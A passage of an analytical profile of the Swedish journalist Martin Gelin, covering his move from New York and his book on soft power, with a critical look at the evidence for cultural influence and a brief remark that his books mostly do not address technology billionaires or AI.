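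The review appeared on 25 November, less than three weeks after Trump won his second term. Publishers need months to turn a manuscript into a hardback, so Gelin had almost certainly made up his mind before the result. He was probably reacting to longer-term changes in the country, which is also how Adlibris describes the book. In about 130 pages, he combines his own experiences with an account of how American society changed during his years there, and argues that current events have deep roots in American history. *White Storm* makes much the same argument at greater length.

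He is fonder of New York than of the United States. The Adlibris reviewer thinks he captures the best of the city and the worst of the country, though with glimpses of an America he loves outside New York. The reviewer wanted to underline sentences and fill the margins with exclamation marks. However, Adlibris was selling the book, and Bonnier owns both Adlibris and DN. A reader on LibraryThing also calls the book a farewell letter and a declaration of love to New York, particularly Brooklyn.

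Gelin's post at DN seems to have ended with the move. The Embassy of Sweden's October 2025 press list doesn't include him among its correspondents or freelancers, and the only DN correspondent it lists in the US is Karl Dalén, in Washington. The same is true of the May 2026 edition, *Swedish Correspondents and Journalists in the United States*. Aftonbladet and Expressen still had people in New York.

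Some biographies still call Gelin DN's US correspondent. One is on *Rules of Attraction*, Mohrbooks Literary Agency's page offering the rights to his next book. It also describes him as working from New York after more than 22 years there, so it probably dates from 2023 or 2024. A newer biography, in the Stockholm School of Economics' *Author talk*, which announces a November 2025 lecture, mentions DN only as the last in a list of publications he has written for. He may well still contribute to the paper. None of these biographies lists a European city as his home.

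### Culture as security policy

The lecture was about *Mjuk makt* (Soft Power), which Volante published on 19 November 2025, according to the bookseller Akademibokhandeln's page for the book. Its subtitle is "Culture and propaganda in the new world order". The English edition, *Rules of Attraction*, was due from Wildfire in Britain in 2026. *Mjuk makt* is Gelin's eleventh book if the two New York guides count.

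The political scientist Joseph Nye coined the term soft power in the late 1980s for a country's ability to influence others through its culture, political ideals and policies instead of force or economic pressure. A diplomat in Gelin's book describes it as influencing foreign countries "without shooting at them". Gelin's examples include the Chinese government's ban on Korean pop music, Nigeria's attempts to recover artefacts from former colonial powers, and Japan's unexpected influence on the sound of reggae.

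Gelin thinks soft power matters most to small countries. Ukraine, Taiwan and South Korea need allies to survive a threat from a stronger neighbour, he argues, and people do more in a crisis for a country they like. He complains that authoritarian states spend enormous sums on culture and propaganda while democracies often treat soft power as a "luxury" they can no longer afford. SSE's *Why Culture and Sport are becoming Strategic Power Tools*, a short report on the lecture, sums up the message as "it is not always the strongest who wins, but the most attractive" and adds that authoritarian states are buying sport as well.

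Gelin was right that democracies were cutting back. In 2025 the Trump administration dismantled USAID, the American foreign aid agency, and tried to close the broadcaster Voice of America.

It is less certain that liking a country leads anyone to defend it. The United States signed its defence treaty with South Korea in 1953, decades before Korean pop music had an audience in America. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania have been among Ukraine's most generous supporters for the size of their economies, but they have their own reasons to fear Russia. Tibet has had enormous sympathy abroad for decades, but no government recognises it as independent.

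The best evidence for a real effect is narrower than Gelin's argument. Benjamin Goldsmith and Yusaku Horiuchi compared public opinion in 58 countries with what their governments did in 2003. Where people thought well of American foreign policy, governments were considerably more willing to send troops to Iraq, even after the researchers allowed for military and economic ties. The effect on less prominent questions, such as votes at the United Nations, was small. So public opinion abroad can matter a great deal when the public is paying attention. But the study measured opinions of American policy, which can differ from opinions of American culture, as when people who love American films oppose the Iraq war.

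The popularity of Korean music also gave China a way to put pressure on South Korea. In 2016, China began restricting Korean entertainment to punish the country for agreeing to host an American missile defence system. That popularity didn't protect South Korea from the pressure, although its government went ahead with the system anyway.

Authoritarian governments' spending on culture abroad does not always make them better liked. In 2005 Stockholm University opened Europe's first Confucius Institute, a centre for Chinese language and culture with funding from Beijing. Sweden's last one closed in 2020. That same year a Chinese court sentenced the Swedish publisher Gui Minhai to ten years in prison, and Pew found that 85 percent of Swedes had an unfavourable view of China. A democracy that wants to be liked may do better by behaving well than by matching China's cultural budget. This is consistent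 with Nye's definition, but it makes the spending gap less alarming.

Gelin has remained a public speaker in Sweden since the move, and the Gothenburg Book Fair listed him as a participant in September 2026.

### Technology billionaires and AI

Judging by publishers' and booksellers' descriptions, none of Gelin's four books on politics and culture since 2018 is mainly about technology billionaires or AI, so most of his writing on those subjects is in his journalism.

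*Rules of Attraction* comes closest, since one of its topics is the US congressional hearings on TikTok, the Chinese-owned video platform. In *Internet är trasigt*, Gelin and Pettersson complained that the private owners of platforms put profit before citizens. The American case against TikTok was largely that a foreign government could collect data on its users or influence what they saw, which would be a danger even if the owners did not seek profit.

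The complaint about private owners would apply easily to the companies that now build AI, since a few of them also have a great deal of power over what people read. But it concerns ownership and regulation, and has little bearing on whether engineers can keep AI systems under control.
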